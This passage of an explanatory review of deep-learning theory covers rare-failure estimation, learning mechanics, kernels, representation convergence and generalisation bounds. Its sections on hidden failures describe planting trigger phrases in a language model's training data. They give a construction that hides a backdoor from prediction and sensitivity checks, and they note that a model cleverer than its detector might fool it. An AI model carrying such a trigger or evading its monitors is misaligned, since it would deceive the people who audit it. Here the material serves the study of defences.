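An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives 1.4. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who needs an estimate does not know the true probabilities and so could not fit this formula.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It also introduces a method that approaches the rare event in stages. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes copies with small random changes, and repeats. If one in ten activations passes each stage and the token appears after six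 stages, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

When the penalties for underestimates and overestimates were about equal, the new method beat the strongest earlier one in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu attribute this tendency to its false assumption that the two uncorrelated parts are independent. Their own method assumes that the fitted distribution from which it generates new activations matches the real one, which may not be true.

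Importance sampling also depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output, which can be impractical. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. Someone who understands that the codes are effectively random can immediately estimate it as 1/2²⁵⁶.

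### Estimating from the weights alone

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself the goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how structure can help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total.

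The advantage depends entirely on the structural claim. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation of its structure, roughly no longer than its list of weights, that would let an algorithm match sampling. The explanation would be in a formal language, and people might find it as incomprehensible as the network itself. It could still serve as an explanatory theory, since an algorithm could use it to derive what the network will do.

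For a single unit, the calculation is simple. Suppose the unit receives two independent inputs from a standard bell curve, multiplies them by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 2, and the chance that the sum exceeds 25 is about 3 in 10 million. Estimating that chance by sampling, even roughly, would take tens of millions of runs.

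In later layers, the inputs no longer follow a bell curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first are the means, the next are the variances and covariances, and the rest measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the network's inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without running the network on any input.

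This works well in wide networks with random weights. Each unit adds up many weakly related contributions, so the sum nearly follows a bell curve and the algorithm can ignore the later cumulants. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a wide enough network, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. The proof assumes that the units compute polynomials, but the experiments mostly used the ordinary kind of unit in the example.

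In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the code.

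The algorithm's advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output of a four-layer network exceeds 3, using about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples. For a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N, sampling has a typical error ten times as large as the probability, so guessing zero would be more accurate. The algorithm's error was under 30% of the probability, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tested until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

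None of these networks had been trained. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order departures from a bell curve important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to build up this information during training, updating it each time the weights change. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

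In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to find better algorithms for random networks. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on 50 networks. It ran every network on the same set of carefully spaced inputs and sped up the arithmetic. Better sampling can therefore also improve the score severalfold without using any knowledge of a particular network's structure. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best algorithms will avoid sampling, as they did in the wide networks.

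If ARC's approach works for trained networks, developers could use it to prevent failures as well as to estimate how likely they are. Ordinary training cannot correct a dangerous behaviour that never occurs in the training examples. An estimate calculated from the weights can be differentiated with respect to them, so gradient descent could reduce the estimated probability of the behaviour before it happened. Wu and colleagues tried training this way by having one small random network learn to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

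### A theorem about hidden failures

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, claim that tests of a model's predictions can never be enough to detect a certain class of failure. They prove that a reliable model and a compromised one can be identical on every measure that depends only on the test inputs, the correct answers and the models' predictions. These measures include accuracy and calibration (how well a model's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur). Yet under new conditions, the compromised model can be less accurate than the reliable one by any amount below 50 percentage points.

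Their proof constructs such a pair. Let s(x) be the reliable model's score for input x, and let v be a feature that is zero in every test input. The compromised model's score is

s(x) + W v(x),

where W is a large number. Since v is always zero in the tests, the two models give exactly the same predictions. After deployment, some inputs have v = 1, and W overwhelms the rest of the score. The orange label is a feature of this kind, and so is a secret phrase that an attacker has trained the model to obey. A second theorem extends the result to features that are almost always close to zero, in which case the test results differ only slightly.

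The researchers propose also checking how strongly each input feature affects the score, which they call the model's explanation. This check would reveal the problem, because the compromised model's score is very sensitive to v even when v is zero.

The theorem is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests, because it applies only to monitors that see nothing but predictions for inputs like those in the test. A tester who intervened by setting v to 1 would expose the compromised model from its predictions alone. This is hard in practice because there are so many possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, the size used in Wu and Hilton's transformers, there are about 112 trillion three-token sequences.

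Access to the model's internals does not guarantee detection either. Suppose the compromised model adds 2W max(v − ½, 0) to the score instead of Wv. This term still equals W when v = 1, but it is flat near v = 0, so the score's sensitivity to v is zero in every test input. The two models now have the same predictions and sensitivities on the test data. An auditor would have to work out from the weights what the model does with inputs absent from the test data.

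The researchers' experiment with a language model produced a failure that their tests missed. They adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, to predict which Telegram messages would be widely forwarded, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages. When the phrase was in 20% of one class of messages, adding it to other messages fooled the model 99% of the time, compared with 39% when the phrase had not been planted. Neither the prediction checks nor the explanation check found anything wrong, because they used clean messages that did not contain the phrase. The researchers report this as a limit of their method.

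### Warnings from inside a network

Interpretability, the study of what a particular trained network computes internally (as opposed to how networks learn in general), should in principle give warning of a failure before it happens. Shakhovska and colleagues' experiments with a simpler Telegram model provide some evidence. The model is a weighted sum of text features, so its explanation is its list of weights. They measured how far this list had moved from a reference list φ₀ by

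S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀),

where φ is the current list and the cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional. They treated values above 0.20 as a warning.

When the researchers planted a rare cue in 80% of the widely forwarded training messages, an attacker who added the cue to other messages succeeded 88% of the time, up from 28%. Measured accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because the cue made the task easier. S rose only from 0.10 to 0.18, so the compromised model would have passed the researchers' own check. Training on just 300 messages with no attack raised S to 0.33. The individual weights were more informative, since half of the 20 features whose influence had grown most came from the cue. An auditor who read that list would probably have noticed the attack.

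In another experiment, the warning came before the predictions got noticeably worse. The researchers deleted the model's smallest weights, as an engineer might to fit it on a cheap device. With 70% of the weights gone, S was 0.26, but the prediction check still gave an acceptable result, failing only when at least 85% were gone. However, deleting weights changes the list of weights by definition, so S would have risen even if the predictions had not got worse.

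The estimates for small transformers are a more demanding test of predicting behaviour from internals. Methods that worked on activations assigned probabilities to outputs that might not appear once in 65,536 runs, and the researchers could check these estimates against billions of runs. However, the researchers had chosen the target token in advance, and a rare token is not necessarily a failure. To apply such methods to a deployed system, a developer would have to define failure precisely enough for a program to recognise it. Wu and Hilton suggest that the program could be another language model, prompted for example to judge whether code contains bugs. The Alignment Research Center warns that a model cleverer than its detector might fool it, and the estimated probability of failure would then be too low even if the calculation was accurate.

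## The attempt to build a general theory of deep learning

The theories of learning rates, scaling laws and rare failures each cover one aspect of a network. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues predicted that such theories will develop into a single scientific theory of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They call this theory learning mechanics, and revised their argument for it in November. If they are right, engineers could one day derive how a network will behave from its design and data. The fourteen researchers include Jeremy Cohen, who helped discover the edge of stability, and Arthur Jacot, whose work on infinitely wide networks appears below, so the group is partly judging its own results.

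### What learning mechanics asks of a theory

These researchers are optimistic because nothing about training is hidden. Engineers know a network's equations, its data and the rule that changes its weights, and they can record every weight at every step. They don't have to infer the rules from observations, as astronomers did with the law of gravity. A theory is still hard to build because the system is complex. Billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has a compact description of data such as text or photographs.

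Simon and colleagues present five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified systems with exact solutions | linear networks | the hydrogen atom |
| Simpler behaviour at infinite size | infinitely wide networks | the ideal gas law |
| Simple laws for overall quantities | scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
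| Rules for how settings interact | learning rates that transfer between widths | the Reynolds number, which predicts turbulence |
| Behaviour common to many systems | similar representations in different networks | critical phenomena in different materials |

The evidence for a general theory of deep learning is uneven. Scaling laws are regularities that still need an explanation, as Kepler's laws did before Newton, and they give theorists a reason to look for a theory.

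Simon and colleagues also set seven standards for a mature theory. It should start from the basic equations of training, contain exact statements, and yield predictions that simple experiments can check. It should treat training, internal representations and final weights together, give insight, help engineers, and have stated limits on where it applies. The last standard matters most for robustness, because users who know those limits know when to stop trusting the theory.

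The programme aims to predict averages, such as the loss over many inputs, rather than prove worst-case guarantees. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Accurate averages are more useful to most engineers than guarantees too weak to apply, but averages can hide rare failures.

### A linear network with an exact solution

A linear network is a neural network without the bends in its internal functions, so each layer only multiplies and adds. In the smallest two-layer version, the output is abx, where x is the input and a and b are the weights. Suppose the correct answer is sx, where s is the strength of the pattern, and the inputs have an average square of 1. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

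τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where the constant τ depends on the learning rate. These equations imply that a² and b² always grow by equal amounts, so weights that start equal stay equal. Simon and colleagues trace such conserved quantities to symmetries. Here, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, and similar symmetries exist in ordinary networks.

Write u = ab for the strength the network has learned so far. If a and b start equal, then

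τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The time needed to grow from u₀ to u is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

If two patterns of strength 4 and 1 each start at a thousandth of their final strength, the network learns half of the stronger one in 0.86τ and half of the weaker one in 3.45τ, which is four times as long. If both start at the same value, u₀ = 0.001, the weaker one takes about 3.3 times as long, and this ratio approaches four as u₀ shrinks.

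In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, a larger linear network learns according to independent copies of this equation, one for each pattern linking inputs to outputs. If there are two patterns, of strengths 4 and 1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.001, then after 1.5τ it has learned 98% of the stronger pattern and 2% of the weaker one.

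The order in which the network learns patterns comes from its depth. A single-layer network obeys τ du/dt = s − u, so it learns half of every pattern after 0.69τ, regardless of the pattern's strength. The deep and single-layer networks end up with the same answers, and nobody could infer the difference in learning order from the finished weights.

Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. In linear networks, small starting weights and extra layers strengthen this tendency. Some researchers think the tendency helps a network learn real patterns before noise. But the strength s measures only how prominent a pattern is in the training data. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. If grass accompanies the cows in most training photographs, a network may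 well learn the grass early. The equation explains why a network learns a prominent pattern first, but it can't predict whether cows in future photographs will also be on grass.

### The neural tangent kernel

Linear networks simplify how the output depends on the input. Jacot and colleagues instead simplified, in 2018, how it depends on the weights. If training moves the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output is approximately

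f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output changes with each weight. This expression is a straight line in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x. The neural tangent kernel is then

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

K measures how much a training step on the input x′ changes the output for x. When K is zero, training on one input leaves the output for the other unchanged.

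Theorists can use this kernel to predict what a network will do with an input missing from its training data, such as an orange label. Suppose the network outputs zero before training, and that K is 1 between two red labels and 0.4 between a red and an orange one. If training on red labels alone raises the output for red to 0.95, the output for orange will rise to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The calculation is longer with more kinds of example, but still feasible. Theorists have also used the kernel to predict the average test error of such networks from their design and the structure of the data, and the predictions match experiments closely.

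The kernel stays fixed only in the lazy regime, where a network's internal features hardly change. If the right answer depends on only one of a thousand inputs, an ordinary network can learn to ignore the rest by strengthening the weights attached to that input. A kernel that treats all the inputs alike at the start continues to do so, and needs far more examples. Predictions from the kernel therefore often overestimate how much data a real network needs. In the parcel example, feature learning could make red and orange more or less alike during training, and the figure of 0.38 would then be wrong.

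The kernel may still be useful for fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's weights change so little during fine-tuning that the straight-line approximation nearly holds.

Theorists have begun to solve models in which the features do change. In *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, Mainali (2026) works through a model by Rubin and collaborators in which the right answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. The hidden weights at first favour no direction, but at a sharp transition groups of them align with the useful one, and performance on new data improves abruptly. The network can also build on an easy part of the task to learn a harder part. The model describes the distribution of weights that fit the data, not the path gradient descent takes to reach them. According to Mainali, no general theory can yet predict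 which features a nonlinear network will learn.

### Whether different networks learn the same representations

A theory tested on one network is more valuable if other networks learn in a similar way. For example, Simon and colleagues describe image generators of different designs that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if one network is trained on pictures and another on text.

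Researchers can test it by showing an image network some pictures and giving a language model their captions. For each picture, they list the ten others that the image network represents most similarly. They make a similar list for its caption using the language model, then count how many items the two lists share.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such comparisons by chance. On many measures of overall similarity, the score expected by chance rises with a network's width. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks therefore have more chances of a high score, since two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

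To remove both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold c that chance rarely exceeds. A raw score T then becomes

(T − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if T is below c. Suppose two small networks score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.15, and two large ones score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.18 and 0.14, so an apparent rise in similarity has turned into a fall.

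After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the overall measures but remained in the comparison of neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this test had changed the kind of quantity measured as well as the scale, because the local measure counted shared links while the overall ones compared distances or other quantities. They therefore built an overall measure that also counts links. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This score also rose with capability after the correction.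 When they also required the shared links to match in length, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

Their evidence for convergence on a global scale is somewhat weaker than it looks. The spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree, so the measure is partly local. Their distance test is also strict. At the middle of its three settings, a shared link counts for almost nothing if its length differs by 10% between the two networks. Together, the two studies support the claim that networks converge on which things are related, but how closely they agree on the strength of those relations depends on how exact a match the test requires.

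Agreement between networks would help theorists apply their results from one network to another, but it isn't evidence that the networks are right. Several pneumonia models of the 1990s learned the same misleading pattern about asthma because they were trained on the same records. A hospital that used one network to check another could therefore find that they agree even though both are wrong.

### Bounds that grew with the data

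Statistical learning theory, for decades the main mathematical approach to machine learning, seeks the guarantees that learning mechanics gives up. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. In the simplest case, a method chooses one of H possible rules using n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every rule is at most

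√(ln(2H/δ) / 2n).

For 1,000 rules, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.01, or one percentage point. A network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^3,200,000 possible settings, which raises the bound to 4.7. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, any error rate is consistent with that bound. Networks of this size turned out to be useful on new data, although the classical theory, read as a forecast, implied that they would be useless.

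Theorists hoped to show that the rules networks learn in practice are simpler than this count suggests. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes a 2016 experiment that ruled out one way of doing so. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly labelled the photographs in a standard dataset, then trained ordinary networks on them in the usual way. One network reproduced the labels of 95.2% of its training photographs, although these had no relation to the images. The same design and training method can therefore memorise random labels or learn real patterns, depending on the data, so no measure of simplicity that ignores the data can distinguish the two.

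Later bounds used properties of the trained weights, such as their size. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested these bounds in 2019. They trained small networks on larger and larger sets of handwritten digits. The error on new digits fell, as expected, but the bounds rose.

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a case in which every bound of this type fails. In a simplified illustration, each example contains a signal and random noise in a million dimensions. After one training step on 10,000 examples, the weights contain the signal and a copy of each example's noise. The signal adds 0.5 to the score, and a positive score means a correct answer. A new example's noise matches none of the stored copies and moves the score by only about 0.1 either way, so the answer is almost always correct. But if the noise in any training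 example is reversed, its stored copy subtracts about 1, which lowers the score to about −0.5 and makes the answer wrong. The reversed examples are exactly as probable as the originals, so a bound that holds for all rules and nearly all samples must allow a gap of almost 100%.

The construction rules out one method of proof, but other explanations remain possible. Nguyen still credits loose bounds with helping to explain why more data usually improves a network. A tighter bound would not help much when conditions change, because the usual bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. Even a perfect bound would not have helped the delivery firm foresee the problem with its new rota. Separate guarantees exist for robustness, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that they may assume attacks that do not resemble natural changes. For example, a guarantee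 against tiny changes to a few pixels does not cover poor lighting in a clinic.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe started instead from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose there are two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a small disc that covers 0.008% of the square of possible settings. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, and the settings form a strip that covers 1%. A setting picked at random is over a hundred times as likely to fall in the strip as in the disc. In a network, simple rules tend to leave more weights free to vary.

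Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast this region shrinks as one demands a lower loss. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it explains the data, approximately favours the rule with the smallest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of examples and L is the rule's average loss. Suppose a simple rule has λ = 10, and a complicated one has λ = 20 but a loss lower by 0.01. The learner prefers the simple rule up to about 9,100 examples and the complicated one after that.

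The formula shows how a huge model can avoid overfitting, and it implies that learning can proceed in jumps. Watanabe's book on the theory appeared in 2009, before the success of deep networks made their lack of overfitting a puzzle. The theory also suggests that a network could change with little warning, since two rules whose losses differ by 0.01 on familiar data could disagree completely on unfamiliar data.

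However, gradient descent does not pick settings at random, and researchers dispute how far the Bayesian results apply to it. Showing that a large model can generalise also does not show that a particular one will. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* nevertheless argues that a useful theory will probably have to build on Watanabe's, because the classical theory starts from the wrong assumptions and pursues the wrong goals. Simon and colleagues see singular learning theory as another set of tools for reaching their own goal.

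### The biology of a single network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features and circuits (groups of connected parts) that produce a trained network's behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare it to biology, their own programme to physics, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Only interpretability would help a hospital that wants to know what its network has learned about asthma.

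The attempt to build a general theory has so far been better at describing mechanisms than at predicting failures. Nguyen notes that several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them after the fact. The theory's basic terms are also unsettled. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still need a clearer account of what a circuit is, and that the confusion comes from questions that look like implementation details.

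Learning mechanics could help by testing the assumptions behind interpretability methods. Many researchers assume, for instance, that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. If a network stored a dangerous behaviour in some other form, an auditor who searched only for directions could miss it. A theory of training might show when the assumption holds. Interpretability research also gives theorists mechanisms to explain, and these often depend on more realistic data than theorists have traditionally used.

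### Objections and replies

One objection is that capable people have tried for decades to build such a theory without success. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They add that some phenomena, such as the apparent convergence of representations, came to light only with the larger networks of the last few years. This is reasonable, but the history of generalisation bounds shows that many skilled researchers can put great effort into an approach that does not work. A better reason for optimism is that theorists now check their ideas against experiments quickly. Nagarajan and Kolter, for example, needed only small networks to discover that the bounds moved in the wrong direction.

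Critics also point to how much solvable models differ from large language models. Simon and colleagues concede this but argue that "local theories" of single components can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole model. Their main example is μP, the rule for transferring learning rates between networks of different widths.

*Quick Paper Review*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considers this little to show for the effort. It argues that the field has mostly explained facts already known, and that deep learning engineers report little use for its theories in language models. The review accepts μP as an exception but adds that one could find it by experiment or derive it from a simple toy model.

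Experiments would have revealed the separate rules for each type of layer only if somebody had thought to vary the layers separately. The point about toy models is correct, since two lines of algebra on a tiny linear network give the right exponents. But that derivation is itself an explanatory theory, so the objection counts against elaborate mathematics, not theory. In a later comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the reviewer reported becoming slightly more positive, at least about research on infinitely wide networks that learn features.

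The review also argues that learning mechanics does not try to discover the algorithm inside any particular network, and so cannot be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues would largely agree, since they say a useful theory must leave out detail. This is a serious limit for safety, because two networks with the same design and data can have the same average loss and still treat orange labels differently, and a theory of averages might not distinguish them.

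Others argue that the missing piece is a theory of data. The no-free-lunch theorem supports them. If every possible way of labelling unseen cases is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other. For example, three unseen parcels have eight possible combinations of on time and late, and any set of predictions is right about half the time on average. Networks succeed because they exploit the structure in real data. One commenter on the review takes the failure of sophisticated theory to explain large language models as evidence that the important complexity lies in the data. The reviewer answers that the theorem also implies that the learner matters, since a rock cannot generalise from any data. Simon and colleagues say that theories of the data and of the learner are both necessary, and they list a theory of natural data among their ten open problems.

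The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that existing theory is useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people cannot oversee AI systems without a theory they understand. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest answer. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude, fits their second point. It also makes the need for an understandable theory harder to meet, because a theory of deep learning as long and obscure as that proof would not help anyone supervise a network, even if it were correct.

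### What the programme offers when conditions change

Mikhail Belkin, another theorist of machine learning, made a stronger claim for theory. According to the summary in Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023), he argued that a mathematical theory of deep learning is a prerequisite for managing its risks. By theory he meant measurable quantities and the patterns they follow, as in physics, not rigorous theorems. "Prerequisite" seems too strong, because, as Nguyen points out, medicine achieves reliable results with only a partial understanding of the body, and AI engineers likewise rely on testing and monitoring where they have no theory.

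Learning mechanics already helps when engineers change the conditions of training. For example, if they double the number of examples in each batch, they can double the learning rate and take half as many steps, and ordinary gradient descent will follow nearly the same path. For methods like Adam, theorists have derived a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. An engineer who made the batch four times as large and applied the gradient descent rule to Adam would quadruple the learning rate when it should only double.

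For linear networks, the theory gives the exact error that any specified change in the world would cause, but it does not indicate which changes to expect. For example, a fully trained linear network that has learned a pattern of strength 4 will have an average squared error of (4 − 3)² = 1 if the true strength falls to 3, and an error of 16 if the pattern disappears. Nguyen writes that existing theory often cannot predict when realistic networks will remain reliable, and that there is no general test for whether an input is too unlike the training data. The newest survey of the field, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), also reports that classical guarantees often fail to explain how large networks behave in practice.

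None of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list is specifically about inputs unlike the training data. The most relevant is the theory of data, where they ask which statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns. If engineers knew the answer, they could monitor those statistics after deployment and treat a change in one as a warning. They would still miss changes that don't affect the inputs, such as the delivery firm's new rota.
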